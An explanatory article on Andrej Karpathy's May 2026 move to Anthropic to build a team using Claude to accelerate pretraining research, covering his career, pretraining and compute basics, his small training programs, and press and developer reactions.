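# Andrej Karpathy's move to Anthropic and the use of Claude to speed up pretraining research

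## What did Karpathy and Anthropic announce in May 2026?

On 19 May 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy announced on X that he had joined Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude AI models. Karpathy was a founding member of OpenAI, a close rival of Anthropic, and later directed AI at Tesla. His job is to build a team that uses Claude to speed up research on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training an AI model.

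Karpathy, his new manager and Anthropic each made a statement, and news reports often conflate the three. TechRadar's *A founding member of OpenAI has joined Anthropic* reprints Karpathy's four-sentence post in full. He wrote that he had joined Anthropic, that the next few years at the frontier of large language models would be "especially formative", and that he was excited to "get back to R&D" and planned to resume his work in education in time. He did not mention pretraining, Claude or a new team. Observer's *Dario Amodei Hires OpenAI Co-Founder Andrej Karpathy in Major Talent Win* (2026) cites his post for the news that he had joined the pretraining team, but that detail came from others.

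Nicholas Joseph, who runs pretraining at Anthropic, welcomed Karpathy on X the same day. "He'll be building a team focused on using Claude to accelerate pretraining research itself," Joseph wrote, adding that he could think of no one better suited to the work.

According to Axios' *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic*, the company said that Karpathy would start that week on the pretraining team, which carries out the big training runs that give Claude its core knowledge and capabilities. Paulina Durán reported in *OpenAI founding member Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic* that he would answer to Joseph. Accounts of his role in the new team differ slightly. Axios said he would help launch it, while Quartz and Joseph said he would build it.

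The Next Web's *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic to supercharge Claude’s pre-training with AI* wrongly puts the announcement on Monday. Axios and Quartz both give Tuesday, and Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Founding Member Andrej Karpathy Takes Role at Anthropic* (2026) is time-stamped 3:41 pm UTC on 19 May, a Tuesday. TechRadar mentioned Joseph's past work at OpenAI and then called him head of "its" pretraining team, which makes him sound like an OpenAI manager, but he heads pretraining at Anthropic.

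### Who Nicholas Joseph is

Joseph spent some years on robotics before joining OpenAI, where he worked on models that write code. He left with Dario and Daniela Amodei, who then founded Anthropic with several colleagues. Quartz describes him as an early hire, which is the safer description because he is not on Anthropic's list of founders. The host of the 80,000 Hours podcast introduced him as a cofounder in a May 2024 interview.

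At the time of that interview he managed more than 40 people. He told the host that he ran only pretraining and that separate teams took over the model afterwards. Anthropic's job advertisement *Research Engineer, Pre-training* gives an idea of what his team does. Its engineers study model architecture, data processing, and optimisers, the procedures that adjust a network as it learns. They also design and analyse experiments, build tools for colleagues, and keep training jobs running across thousands of chips.

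### Language models and pretraining

A large language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. It takes in text and gives a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. To produce an answer, software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again.

Pretraining sets the parameters. They start as random numbers, so the first predictions are worthless. The training program feeds the network text from a very large collection, compares each prediction with the actual next token, and adjusts the parameters slightly to make that token more probable. It repeats this across trillions of tokens. The network learns grammar, facts, programming languages and a fair amount of reasoning along the way, because they all help with prediction.

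Researchers track progress with the pretraining loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text that it has not seen. If the model gave the correct tokens in a test text the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to p_N, the loss is

L = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

A model's loss would be zero if it always gave the correct token a probability of 1, and about 0.69 if that probability were always one half. Some researchers prefer to quote perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between.

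Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI, published the losses of the company's models in November 2026. GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91, and the newest models were below 0.8. If these figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability that the model gave to the correct token rose from about 37% for GPT-3.5 to 40% for GPT-4. The two models differed greatly in what they could do, despite this seemingly small gain. Pachocki also reported that OpenAI's models began to produce groundbreaking mathematics after the company upgraded to a model with a loss of about 0.76, or a typical probability of 47%.

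OpenAI measured these figures on its own internal code. Loss on one body of text is a poor guide to loss on another, so the figures cannot be compared directly with Anthropic's. The loss also cannot fall to zero, because no text is completely predictable, and Pachocki acknowledges that the lowest achievable loss is unknown.

### What post-training adds

After pretraining, a network only continues text, so it may well follow a question with a list of further questions. Post-training turns it into an assistant. Developers first train it on examples of good answers, then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a scoring system grades the attempts, and training makes the successful behaviour more likely. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that this stage teaches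 models to solve science problems, write code and be helpful, honest and harmless, among other things.

The loss reflects none of this, because it measures the model as it was at the end of pretraining. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on Kaplan's article, gives almost the same pretraining loss, about 0.904, for two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1. On an index of general capability that Anthropic uses, GPT-4o scored 127 and o1 scored 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a clearly better loss, 0.876, but scored 137, lower than o1. Better pretraining can therefore make a model stronger, but developers can also make large gains without it. Joseph's post assigned Karpathy's team to pretraining.

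### Why the runs cost so much

Compute is the amount of calculation used in training or in an experiment. By a common rule of thumb, pretraining takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token of text. A hypothetical model with 200 billion parameters, trained on 20 trillion tokens, would therefore need 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³), or 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations. A single modern AI chip sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would take about 1,900 years to do this. Ten thousand such chips would take about ten weeks without breakdowns. Real models need compute of this order. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to Kaplan's figures in IT之家.

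Joseph told 80,000 Hours in 2024 that pretraining had historically used a very large share of total compute, perhaps 99% in many cases. Developers have since put much more effort into reinforcement learning, so the share has probably fallen. In May 2026, though, The Next Web still described pretraining as the most expensive part of building a model like Claude.

With that much at stake in a full-size run, researchers test new ideas on cheap versions first and work up to expensive ones, Joseph explained. They rely on scaling laws, fitted curves that predict how the loss will fall as the model, the data and the compute grow. Testing an idea might take anywhere from a day to months, depending on how complicated it is. He thought the main bottlenecks at Anthropic at that time were people and time, more than compute or data. He said this two years before Karpathy arrived, but it suggests why a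 head of pretraining would want a team like this one, since a model that can do part of a researcher's work eases the shortage of researchers.

### What "using Claude" means here

The plan almost certainly involves Claude as an agent, a language model that acts in steps with tools. Unlike a plain chatbot, which stops after it answers, an agent gets a goal and access to a computer. The model writes a command or some code, the software around it runs that and passes back the output, and the model uses the output to choose its next step. Karpathy has described agents similarly, saying that the agent inspects the user's computer, takes actions to make things work and "debugs things in the loop" (quoted in Brian Buntz, 2026, *Why Anthropic hired OpenAI co-founder and Software 3.0 proponent Karpathy*).

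If a researcher wants to know whether a change to the optimiser lowers the loss, Claude could edit the training code, start a short run on a small model, repair the code if the run crashes, and report how the loss compares with that of the unmodified version. Karpathy had already built something similar. In March 2026 he let an agent work unsupervised for two days on the training code of a small language model, a method he named autoresearch. Eva Roytburg (2026), in *Andrej Karpathy, OpenAI founding member and inventor of ‘vibe coding’*, concluded that teaching this method "looks, more or less, like his new job". Roytburg's guess is reasonable, but Joseph does not mention autoresearch in his post.

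The Claude that helps with an experiment is a finished model, and its parameters don't change when it writes training code. That code is used to train another network, so any improvement appears in a later model. The Next Web wrote of Claude speeding up "its own pre-training pipeline" and connected the job with recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train their own successors. Joseph announced something more modest, a team of people who use Claude in their research.

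### What Anthropic did not disclose

Anthropic said little publicly about Karpathy beyond his role, as Buntz noted that day. The company did not say how many people the team would have, how much compute it could use, what targets it had to meet, or whether it would publish its results.

Without a target, it is unclear what "accelerate" means. It could refer to a single task, one researcher's output, or the rate at which Anthropic's models improve, and speeding up one may not speed up the others. If Claude wrote the code for an experiment in a tenth of the time, but the experiment still ran for three weeks on the same chips, the next model would arrive hardly any sooner. The compute budget therefore matters as much as the headcount, since agents can propose experiments far faster than a fixed stock of chips can run them.

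The silence about publication is less surprising. Kaplan writes that AI developers rarely share even their loss curves, and Pachocki acknowledged that releasing OpenAI's gave competitors a clearer view of where the company stood. Anthropic replied by publishing its own curve on 4 December 2026, more than six months after it hired Karpathy.

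## Who is Andrej Karpathy?

Andrej Karpathy is a Slovak-Canadian AI researcher who has worked in both company research and teaching. Born in Bratislava in 1986, he moved to Toronto with his family at 15. According to Karpathy's website, he studied computer science and physics at the University of Toronto, where he attended the classes and reading groups of Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning (training neural networks with many layers). For his master's degree at the University of British Columbia, he worked on controllers for moving figures in realistic physics simulations.

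### Stanford, 2011 to 2015

Karpathy's doctoral supervisor at Stanford was Fei-Fei Li, who led the creation of ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photographs for testing image recognition. His thesis, *Connecting Images and Natural Language*, deals with programs that describe pictures in words. In such a program, a convolutional network scans the picture for patterns such as edges and textures and converts it into a list of numbers. A recurrent network then uses those numbers to write a caption one word at a time, carrying forward a summary of what came before. During training, the program compares each predicted word with the next word of a human-written caption. Language models learn in much the same way, but from text alone.

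He also released char-rnn, which trains a small recurrent language model to predict the next character of whatever text the user supplies. His 2015 blog post about it appeared three years before OpenAI's first GPT. He also did two internships at Google, where he worked on learning from video, and one at DeepMind, where he worked on reinforcement learning.

Karpathy designed Stanford's first deep learning course, CS231n, and was its main instructor. Enrolment grew from 150 students in 2015 to 750 in 2017.

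### A founding member of OpenAI

Karpathy was still a doctoral candidate when OpenAI launched in December 2015. In an interview that month, republished by the Future of Life Institute, he described how OpenAI began. Greg Brockman, who had left the payments company Stripe, was considering a research-focused AI startup and asked people in the field about it.

News reports call Karpathy either a "co-founder" or a "founding member" of OpenAI. Axios used "co-founder" in its headline and "founding member" in its text. OpenAI's announcement names Ilya Sutskever as research director and Brockman as chief technology officer, then lists seven "other founding members", including Karpathy and John Schulman. Observer calls Schulman a co-founder and Karpathy a founding member, although the announcement puts them in the same list.

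"Founding member" is the better term, and Karpathy uses it himself. "Co-founder" is defensible if it means a member of the original team, but it may suggest that he set up or funded OpenAI. Fortune (2015) named Elon Musk, Reid Hoffman, Peter Thiel, Sam Altman and Jessica Livingston among OpenAI's donors.

Karpathy stayed as a research scientist until 2017. He co-wrote a paper on PixelCNN++, a network that generates an image by predicting each pixel from the earlier ones. He also worked on World of Bits, a platform for training agents to do tasks on web pages with a keyboard and mouse. Those agents were far weaker than today's, but the aim was similar.

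### Tesla and the data engine

In June 2017 Musk hired Karpathy to direct AI at Tesla. According to court documents quoted by Observer, Musk called him "arguably the #2 guy in computer vision", behind Sutskever, and wrote in an email that OpenAI's people would "want to kill me".

Karpathy led the computer vision team for Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, until 2022. His team labelled the data, trained the networks and deployed them on Tesla's own chip. The networks used video from eight cameras to identify lane lines, vehicles, traffic lights and other features of the road.

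In a talk at *Tesla Autonomy Day 2019*, Karpathy explained why a large collection of random images was not enough. Most of them would show a car going straight along a highway. A network trained on them might predict straight lane lines on a curving residential street, because nothing in the data had taught it otherwise. The team could not simply tell the network which parts of the picture mattered. It had to supply labelled examples of the cases that went wrong, using a process that Karpathy called the data engine:

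1. The team trains a network on an initial set of labelled images and installs it in cars.
2. Software in the cars looks for signs of a mistake, such as an uncertain prediction or a driver taking over, and sends back the images.
3. Engineers add the failure to a set of tests, so that they can check whether later versions fix it.
4. They ask the fleet for many more images of the same kind. If the network does badly in tunnels, for example, they request tunnels.
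5. People label the new images correctly, and the team adds them to the training data.
6. The team retrains the network, sends it to the cars and starts again.

When Karpathy arrived, the network detected a car with a bicycle on its back as two objects. This was a reasonable description of the picture, but it could confuse the software that planned the car's movements. The team took a few such images, used a machine learning tool to find similar ones across the fleet, and labelled each as a single car. After retraining, the network handled these cases better.

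Some tasks did not require human labelling. To train a network to predict when another car was about to cut in, engineers collected recordings from the fleet in which a car had moved into the Tesla's lane. They labelled the moments before the move automatically, since the recording showed what happened next. This gave them about half a million images. They ran the network in "shadow mode", in which it made predictions but had no control over the car. The team used false alarms and missed cut-ins from the fleet for further training, and let the network influence the driving only when the error rates were low enough.

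By 2021 the operation was much larger. Dynamically Typed, a machine learning newsletter, summarised a conference talk in which Karpathy described 221 triggers for collecting useful footage. Large networks that were too slow to run in a car helped people label the footage. The team repeated the loop seven times to build a dataset of one million ten-second videos, about 2,800 hours of driving, with six billion labelled objects. The dataset took up 1.5 petabytes, and Tesla trained on it with a supercomputer made of NVIDIA A100 chips.

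Like this work, pretraining requires a large and varied dataset, reliable training software, and tests that show whether a new version is better. In both, the choice of data can matter as much as the design of the network. The cut-in project is especially close to pretraining because later frames of the video provided the labels, just as the next token in a text provides the correct answer for a language model.

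Tesla's team could find a particular fault, collect examples of it and retrain. Karpathy said in 2019 that training a network typically took hours or days. A full-size pretraining run is too slow and expensive to repeat for every fault, so researchers have to predict from small experiments how their choices will work at full size, and they leave many specific faults to post-training. Karpathy's work on the data engine gave him long experience of improving networks through data, but it did not involve this kind of forecasting.

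### Back at OpenAI, 2023 to 2024

Karpathy announced his return to OpenAI on 9 February 2023 and left about a year later. According to an older copy of his website, he built a small team and "improved GPT-4 on ChatGPT". The later version states more specifically that he built a new team that worked on "midtraining and synthetic data generation".

Midtraining comes between pretraining and post-training. The model still learns by predicting text, but on a smaller, more carefully chosen collection, often with more mathematics, code or long documents. Synthetic data is training material that a model has written, such as worked solutions or rewritten web pages. Developers use it where good human-written text is scarce.

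The two descriptions are compatible, since better midtraining could well have improved GPT-4 in ChatGPT. This part of his career most resembles his work at Anthropic, because the methods are closely related to pretraining and a team that generates synthetic data already uses one model to help train another. Karpathy has not published an account of what the team built or how much its work helped.

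### Eureka Labs and vibe coding

A week after he left OpenAI, Karpathy published a two-hour lecture on building a tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI, noted that many people had hoped Karpathy's departure would mean more teaching videos. In July 2024 Karpathy founded Eureka Labs, a company that planned to combine courses by human teachers with AI teaching assistants. Its first product was to be LLM101n, a course in which students would build their own language model.

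The course was still in development in October 2025, when Karpathy released nanochat, a program intended as its final project. Meanwhile, he continued to teach on YouTube, where his channel had more than 1.4 million subscribers by May 2026. His move to Anthropic appears to have put both the company and the course on hold, since he wrote that he would resume his work in education "in time".

Karpathy became known to a wider public through a post on X in February 2025. It described a "new kind of coding" he called vibe coding, in which a person says in plain language what a program should do and lets a model write it. He had throwaway weekend projects in mind, but people soon applied the term to AI-assisted programming in general, and Collins Dictionary made it Word of the Year. Roytburg points out that the model Karpathy mentioned in the post was Anthropic's. Karpathy later used a broader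 term, Software 3.0, for programming in ordinary language.

### Small, complete training programs

Karpathy's most distinctive work is a series of short programs that train neural networks from start to finish. They leave out most of the options in commercial software, so that one person can read all the code and change it.

The smallest, micrograd, shows how a network learns. It records each step of a calculation, then works backwards to find how a small change in each parameter would affect the error. Suppose a network has one parameter, w, and predicts w × x when the correct answer is y. Its squared error and the slope of that error are:

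E = (w × x − y)²

dE/dw = 2x × (w × x − y)

If w is 2, x is 3 and y is 5, the error is 1 and the slope is 6. The slope is positive, so a smaller w would reduce the error. Subtracting one hundredth of the slope from w lowers it to 1.94 and the error to about 0.67. Pretraining repeatedly makes this kind of adjustment to billions of parameters at once.

His later programs train language models, and most are designed to reproduce GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019 in sizes from 124 million to about 1.6 billion parameters. Karpathy's nanoGPT came out around the start of 2023 and had about 600 lines of Python (Willison, 2023, *nanoGPT*). Its documentation describes reproducing the smallest GPT-2 in about four days on eight A100 chips.

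In 2024 he rewrote the training process in about 4,000 lines of C and CUDA, the language for programming NVIDIA's chips, and called the result llm.c. According to Willison's *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20* (2024), it could train the smallest GPT-2 on the same number of chips in an hour and a half. Much of the saving came from training on less text, about 10 billion tokens. Karpathy later used llm.c to reproduce the full-size GPT-2 for $672, according to *Former Tesla AI Director reproduces GPT-2 in 24 hours for only $672* (Tom's Hardware).

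nanochat is the most complete of the programs. nanoGPT covered only pretraining, but nanochat also includes the tokenizer, post-training, tests and a web page for talking to the finished model. It had about 8,000 lines of code at its release (Willison, 2025, *nanochat*). Running it for four hours on rented chips cost about $100 and produced a model that could hold a simple conversation. The original documentation for *nanochat* also describes a larger model with 1.9 billion parameters, trained on 38 billion tokens for about $800. This model outperformed GPT-2 but fell far short of GPT-5.

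| Program and date | What it trained | Time and chips | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's original, 2019 | GPT-2, full size | 168 hours, 32 TPU v3 | $43,000 |
| nanoGPT, January 2023 | GPT-2, smallest size | 4 days, 8 A100 | not given |
| llm.c, May 2024 | GPT-2, smallest size | 90 minutes, 8 A100 | $20 |
| llm.c, July 2024 | GPT-2, full size | 24 hours, 8 H100 | $672 |
| nanochat, October 2025 | a simple chatbot | 4 hours, 8 H100 | $100 |
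| nanochat, January 2026 | a model that beats full-size GPT-2 | 3.04 hours, 8 H100 | $73 |
| nanochat, March 2026 | a model that beats full-size GPT-2 | 2.02 hours, 8 H100 | $48 |

For the 2026 entries, "beats" means a higher score on CORE, which combines 22 tests of knowledge and reasoning. Karpathy calculated that the cost of reaching GPT-2's level had fallen about 600-fold in seven years, or by a factor of 2.5 each year (quoted in Willison, 2026). The drop reflects faster chips as well as better software and data, so it doesn't measure research progress alone.

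By spring 2026 Karpathy was presenting nanochat mainly as a research tool. The newer documentation, Karpathy's *nanochat* (2025), calls it an "experimental harness" and no longer mentions LLM101n. A public leaderboard ranks changes by how quickly they bring a model to GPT-2's level. In early February Karpathy cut the time from 3.04 to 2.76 hours, partly by using less precise numbers and processing more tokens per step. In March another contributor cut it to 2.02 hours by switching to a better dataset.

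Karpathy writes in the documentation that he changes something in the code, trains a 12-layer model for about five minutes, and checks whether the change helped. A single setting, the model's depth (its number of layers), determines its width, learning rate and length of training, and he accepts only changes that work at every depth. This is small-scale pretraining research, and as in larger projects, he has to show that an improvement on a small model carries over to a larger one.

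Karpathy wrote the first version of nanochat almost entirely by hand. He had tried Claude and OpenAI's Codex as agents a few times and found them "net unhelpful", according to a comment quoted in the online discussion *Interesting exchange on the use of AI coding tools*. He suspected that the code was too unlike what the models had seen in training. Five months later, he had an agent tune this sort of code in his autoresearch experiment.

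### His experience with the largest pretraining runs

Karpathy has little public record of pretraining models at the largest scale. Observer wrote that he contributed to OpenAI's early GPT models before he left in 2017, but this is doubtful, because OpenAI published the first of them in June 2018. He was also away for GPT-2 and GPT-3. GPT-4 came out less than five weeks after he announced his return, so OpenAI must have pretrained it without him.

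The best evidence concerns GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) dates the newest pretraining data for text and voice to October 2023, when Karpathy worked at the company. It credits him as a "core contributor" on language, along with more than 150 other people, but does not list him among the leads for pretraining, pretraining data, architecture or optimisation. OpenAI did not specify what each core contributor did, but midtraining or synthetic data would fit his own description of the job.

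Karpathy therefore contributed to a frontier model and led a team whose work was closely related to pretraining, but there is no public evidence that he directed one of the largest training runs. He may have been more involved in them than the credits show, since AI companies disclose little about who does what.

His own programs train models with far less computation than GPT-4 needed. A nanochat model at GPT-2's level takes about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations to train. GPT-4 took an estimated 2.1 × 10²⁵, according to the online encyclopedia article *Products and applications of OpenAI*, or about 500,000 times as many. Runs of that size have problems that are rare in a two-hour job on eight chips, such as hardware failures, training that becomes unstable after weeks, and improvements that disappear as the model grows. Joseph's team already handles such runs at Anthropic, so Karpathy can draw on its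 experience while his own group tests ideas on smaller models.

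## Why did he go back to a large AI company, and why Anthropic?

In his post of 19 May, Karpathy wrote that he was going back to a large AI company because he expected the coming years at the frontier to be "especially formative" and wanted to return to research. He would postpone his work on education. He did not explain why he chose Anthropic. The closest he came was writing that he was excited "to join the team here".

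Seven months earlier, in October 2025, Karpathy had explained why he was not doing AI research. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* that he felt "some amount of determinism around the things that AI labs are doing". He said he could help the labs but doubted that he would "uniquely improve" their work. His bigger fear was that AI would leave people disempowered, and he thought he could do more about that through teaching. He wanted Eureka to become an elite technical school, which he compared to Starfleet Academy in *Star Trek*.

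Even then, he could not build the AI tutor he wanted for the school. He had learned Korean from a tutor who could tell from a short conversation what he knew, and who then kept giving him material of the right difficulty. He told Patel that no model came close to doing this, so he was preparing a more conventional course first.

By March 2026 he had a different doubt about teaching. He told the podcast No Priors that he had reduced the code for training a language model to 200 lines of Python. A year earlier he would have made a video explaining it, but now anyone could ask an agent to do that, in their own language and with endless patience. He saw the 200 lines as his contribution, and the teaching that followed as "not my domain anymore". He didn't mention this in his May post, but it helps to explain why he was willing to put education aside.

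### How his view of agents changed

Patel recorded his interview within days of nanochat's release, when Karpathy was still annoyed with the agents he had tried on it. Karpathy said some programmers refused to use language models, some wrote their own code and let a model complete the lines, and some handed whole tasks to an agent. He mostly did the second, saying, "For now, autocomplete is my sweet spot."

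He gave Patel an example of what had gone wrong. nanochat trains a model on eight chips at once, and the chips have to combine their results before the parameters change. Programmers usually use a standard component for this. Karpathy had written his own, and the agents kept trying to replace it with the standard one. They also added error handling he did not want and used outdated functions. He had found the agents helpful for routine code and for rewriting the tokenizer in Rust, a language he was still learning. For the tokenizer, he had a Python version he fully understood and tests to check the Rust one.

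Karpathy used the word "slop" when he accused the AI industry of pretending that the results were amazing. A few sentences later, he called the models themselves amazing but said they still needed a lot of work.

Patel pointed out that many forecasts of very rapid progress assume agents will take over the work of AI researchers, while Karpathy was saying that agents were worst at unfamiliar code. Karpathy agreed. "They're not very good at code that has never been written before," he said, and this was part of why he expected progress to take longer than others did. The job he accepted in May makes sense only if agents can be useful in AI research.

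Karpathy's public comments changed within about ten weeks, as the posts collected in *Andrej Karpathy Joins Anthropic* (Alberto, 2026) show. On 19 December he praised Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, as a new way of interacting with AI, like "a little spirit/ghost" living on the user's computer. A week later he wrote, "I've never felt this much behind as a programmer." He thought he could be ten times more powerful if he learned to combine the tools that had appeared over the past year, and he blamed his failure to do so on a lack of skill.

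By 25 February he had more confidence in the tools. He wrote that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since", with "a number of asterisks". He said the newer models did better work and could keep going coherently through long tasks. Willison quotes an April post in which Karpathy explained why models had improved so much faster at programming than at, say, writing. His reasons were that a program either passes its tests or fails them, which suits reinforcement learning, and that business customers will pay for the improvement.

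In the No Priors interview, released on 20 March, host Sarah Guo recalled finding Karpathy hard at work and hearing that he had to "express my will to my agents for 16 hours a day". Karpathy said he had been in a state of "AI psychosis" since December, meaning he was obsessed with finding out what had become possible. He felt nervous when he had not used up his subscriptions, as he had when his chips stood idle during his doctorate. *OpenAI cofounder says he hasn't written a line of code in months* (Ma, 2026) reports that he had gone from writing 80% of his code himself to writing 20%, and then to typing almost none.

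Alberto calls this a 180-degree turn. That fits how Karpathy worked, but his forecasts may have changed less. When he told Patel that useful agents would take a decade, he meant something like an employee or an intern, able to learn on the job and use a computer as a person does. Progress in coding agents doesn't refute that forecast. Willison pointed out at the time that his own definition of agents was different, and that coding agents had already arrived.

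In March, Karpathy still complained that using an agent felt like talking to a brilliant PhD student and a 10-year-old at the same time, and he warned that automating too much too early would produce something "net not useful". But by then he had seen an agent improve his training code in the autoresearch experiment, which he had not expected to work.

### What he had said about working in a frontier lab

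On 12 March Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, publicly asked why Karpathy was not at a frontier lab (a company building the most capable models) at such a pivotal time. Guo put the question to Karpathy on No Priors, saying he could be running his experiments with a lot of computing power and a group of colleagues.

Karpathy first said that people at large AI companies expect their technology to change humanity dramatically and also stand to profit from it. He recalled that OpenAI's founders had set out to resolve this conflict of interest, and he thought nobody had fully done so yet.

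He also worried about his freedom to speak. Inside a lab, he said, "there are certain things you can't say", and others the organisation would like you to say. Nobody forces you, but you feel the pressure in awkward conversations and odd looks. He felt "a bit more aligned with humanity" outside the labs. He also doubted that an employee, who can contribute ideas but is not in charge, would have much influence when the stakes became really high.

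Later in the interview he said he would like to see more frontier labs, and that he did not want two or three people making the important decisions behind closed doors. He also wanted openly available models to stay only months behind the best closed ones. Anthropic is an odd choice for someone with these views, since it mostly keeps its models proprietary, as VentureBeat noted.

But Karpathy also feared losing touch if he stayed outside the labs. The labs are opaque and work on things that outsiders have not seen, so an outsider's judgment "will start to drift". He said this made him nervous, because he would no longer understand how the newest systems worked internally. His ideal was to go "back and forth" between the labs and outside, and he suggested that a lab might have him for a while to do some good work.

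Two months later he joined Anthropic. The move addresses his fear of losing touch, but not his objections about money, speech and influence, unless he plans a short stay. Alberto thinks Karpathy chose relevance over independence, and Karpathy's own words support that. They would be weaker evidence if he was already talking to Anthropic in March, because he might have been explaining a decision he had half made. Neither Karpathy nor Anthropic has said when the talks began.

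His worry about speech soon proved justified, at least in how people heard him. In June he praised Claude Tag, which puts Claude into the workplace chat program Slack, as the third major redesign of how people use language models. Some of his followers responded that he had become a "company man", according to Wallstreetcn's *卡帕西删除Anthropic简介，入职68天疑似已离职*, a Chinese report from July. He may well have meant the praise, since he had described Claude Code in similar terms in December, five months before he joined Anthropic. But his readers can no longer be sure, because he now works for the company that sells the product.

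### Explanations for choosing Anthropic

**Computing power and unreleased models.** Karpathy's earlier remarks give good reason to think he wanted both. He called his own experiments a "little playpen" for the idea of language models improving language models, and pointed out that the frontier labs had tens of thousands of chips. He told Guo that the most interesting project was to automate experiments on small models as far as possible and then extend the results to large ones, and he guessed that the labs were already doing this. He could not have done it at full scale on his own, and he had said that he wanted to know what the labs were building.

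He could also have started his own company. Anonymous commenters on the programmers' forum Hacker News discussed this under a post by dmarcos, *I’ve joined Anthropic*. One thought Karpathy could raise a billion dollars at once but would then spend his time on hiring, performance reviews and board meetings. Another said a new company would take too long to catch up. Both points are sensible guesses about his preferences.

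These reasons explain why Karpathy went back to a frontier lab, but not why he chose Anthropic. OpenAI and Google also have vast numbers of chips and unreleased models, and he wrote in March that "all LLM frontier labs" would automate research in this way.

Karpathy's earlier comments suggest that he may have joined Anthropic partly because he liked Claude. He singled out Claude Code in December, and on No Priors he said that it had a good personality and felt "like a teammate". When Claude praised one of his ideas, he felt that he had slightly deserved it, and he noticed himself trying to earn more. He found a competing tool much drier. But in October he was turning to OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro for difficult questions, and in March he was advising people to switch between rival agents when they reached their usage limits. He has not said that liking Claude was a reason for joining, but an admirer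 of Claude Code would naturally be drawn to a job that consists of using Claude for research.

**Anthropic's momentum.** Axios described the company as a magnet for respected technical people, and Roytburg wrote that it "can't seem to stop winning", with investors reportedly discussing a valuation close to $1 trillion. Neither offered evidence that this influenced Karpathy. Caixin's *【商圈】超级科技网红卡帕希* (2026) claimed more specifically that he joined to be at the very front of the era of AI agents. This is still a guess about why he chose Anthropic, but it resembles what he told Guo in March: "I want to be at the forefront of it."

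There is no public evidence that OpenAI made Karpathy an offer or that he considered going back for a third time. The Decoder's *Prominent AI researcher Andrej Karpathy picks Anthropic over former home OpenAI* nevertheless presents the move as a choice between the two companies and a clear loss for OpenAI. It was certainly a loss in reputation.

**Mission and research freedom.** *Anthropic just made one of the biggest hires in AI*, a TheStreet article in the Miami Herald, argues that the hire reflects Anthropic's mission and the freedom it gives researchers. Its argument is that Anthropic won Karpathy without matching the $100 million signing bonuses Meta had reportedly offered some OpenAI staff. However, the article gives no figure for his pay and does not report that Meta tried to hire him, so the comparison is unsupported and the explanation is a guess. Research freedom is an especially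 doubtful motive, since Karpathy had just described the pressures of working inside a lab. The mission is more plausible, given his fear that AI will disempower people, but he did not mention it in his post.

Equity ahead of a stock market listing may have been one reason. When Karpathy joined, The Next Web reported a valuation of roughly $800 billion and a possible listing as early as late 2026. At that valuation, a 0.01% stake would have been worth $80 million. One Hacker News commenter imagined a grant of at least $1 billion, about 0.125% of the company, and another expected him to stay until the listing and then leave. Neither had information about his contract, and Anthropic did not announce his pay.

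He very probably received some equity, since AI companies normally pay senior researchers partly in shares, but it is unclear whether this swayed him. His remarks on No Priors show that he knew how such a stake could compromise him, and he took the job anyway. He may have wanted the money, or he may have accepted the stake as a drawback of the work. Several commenters thought he was already rich enough not to need it. Others called him a "celebrity hire" who would raise the value of the listing, but that would be a motive for Anthropic to hire him and is little evidence of why he accepted.

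## How did people react, and are researchers moving from OpenAI to Anthropic?

Karpathy's post drew nearly 3 million views on X within an hour, Roytburg reported. When dmarcos shared it on Hacker News, readers gave it 1,328 points in 19 hours. Reporters mostly treated the news as a victory for Anthropic over OpenAI, while many developers were more interested in whether he would keep teaching.

### Reactions to the hire

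Joseph's welcome was the warmest reaction from inside the industry. In March, Noam Brown of OpenAI had asked why Karpathy was not at a frontier lab. Two months later, Karpathy joined Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI.

The business press covered the hire as a win for Anthropic. Axios called it "a major coup", The Next Web "a significant talent coup" and Observer "a significant win". Gizmodo's *OpenAI Cofounder Andrej Karpathy Joins Anthropic as Sam Altman’s Fortunes Turn* described Anthropic as a company founded by "OpenAI exiles" that was now adding one more.

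Anthropic's finances added to the interest in Karpathy's move. Observer reported that the company was negotiating a $30 billion funding round at a $900 billion valuation, which would put it ahead of OpenAI at $852 billion. Anthropic's revenue was running at more than $30 billion a year in April, against a reported $24 billion for OpenAI in March. Observer warned that the two revenue figures are not directly comparable, because OpenAI's leaves out sales through cloud partners. With a stock market listing possible within months, a famous recruit was useful publicity for Anthropic. But Karpathy had only just started, so none of these outlets could know what he would contribute.

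Developers knew Karpathy mainly through his lectures and small training programs. One of them, tedggh, called him "a great educator" in the dmarcos thread and hoped he would keep teaching on the side, but expected confidentiality agreements to get in the way. Alberto, who calls Karpathy the most beloved AI teacher in the world, thought the move surprised most people partly because Karpathy likes to share his work and speak freely. Frontier labs allow little of either. Karpathy's complaints about coding agents in October 2025 had carried extra weight because he did not work for a company that sold them.

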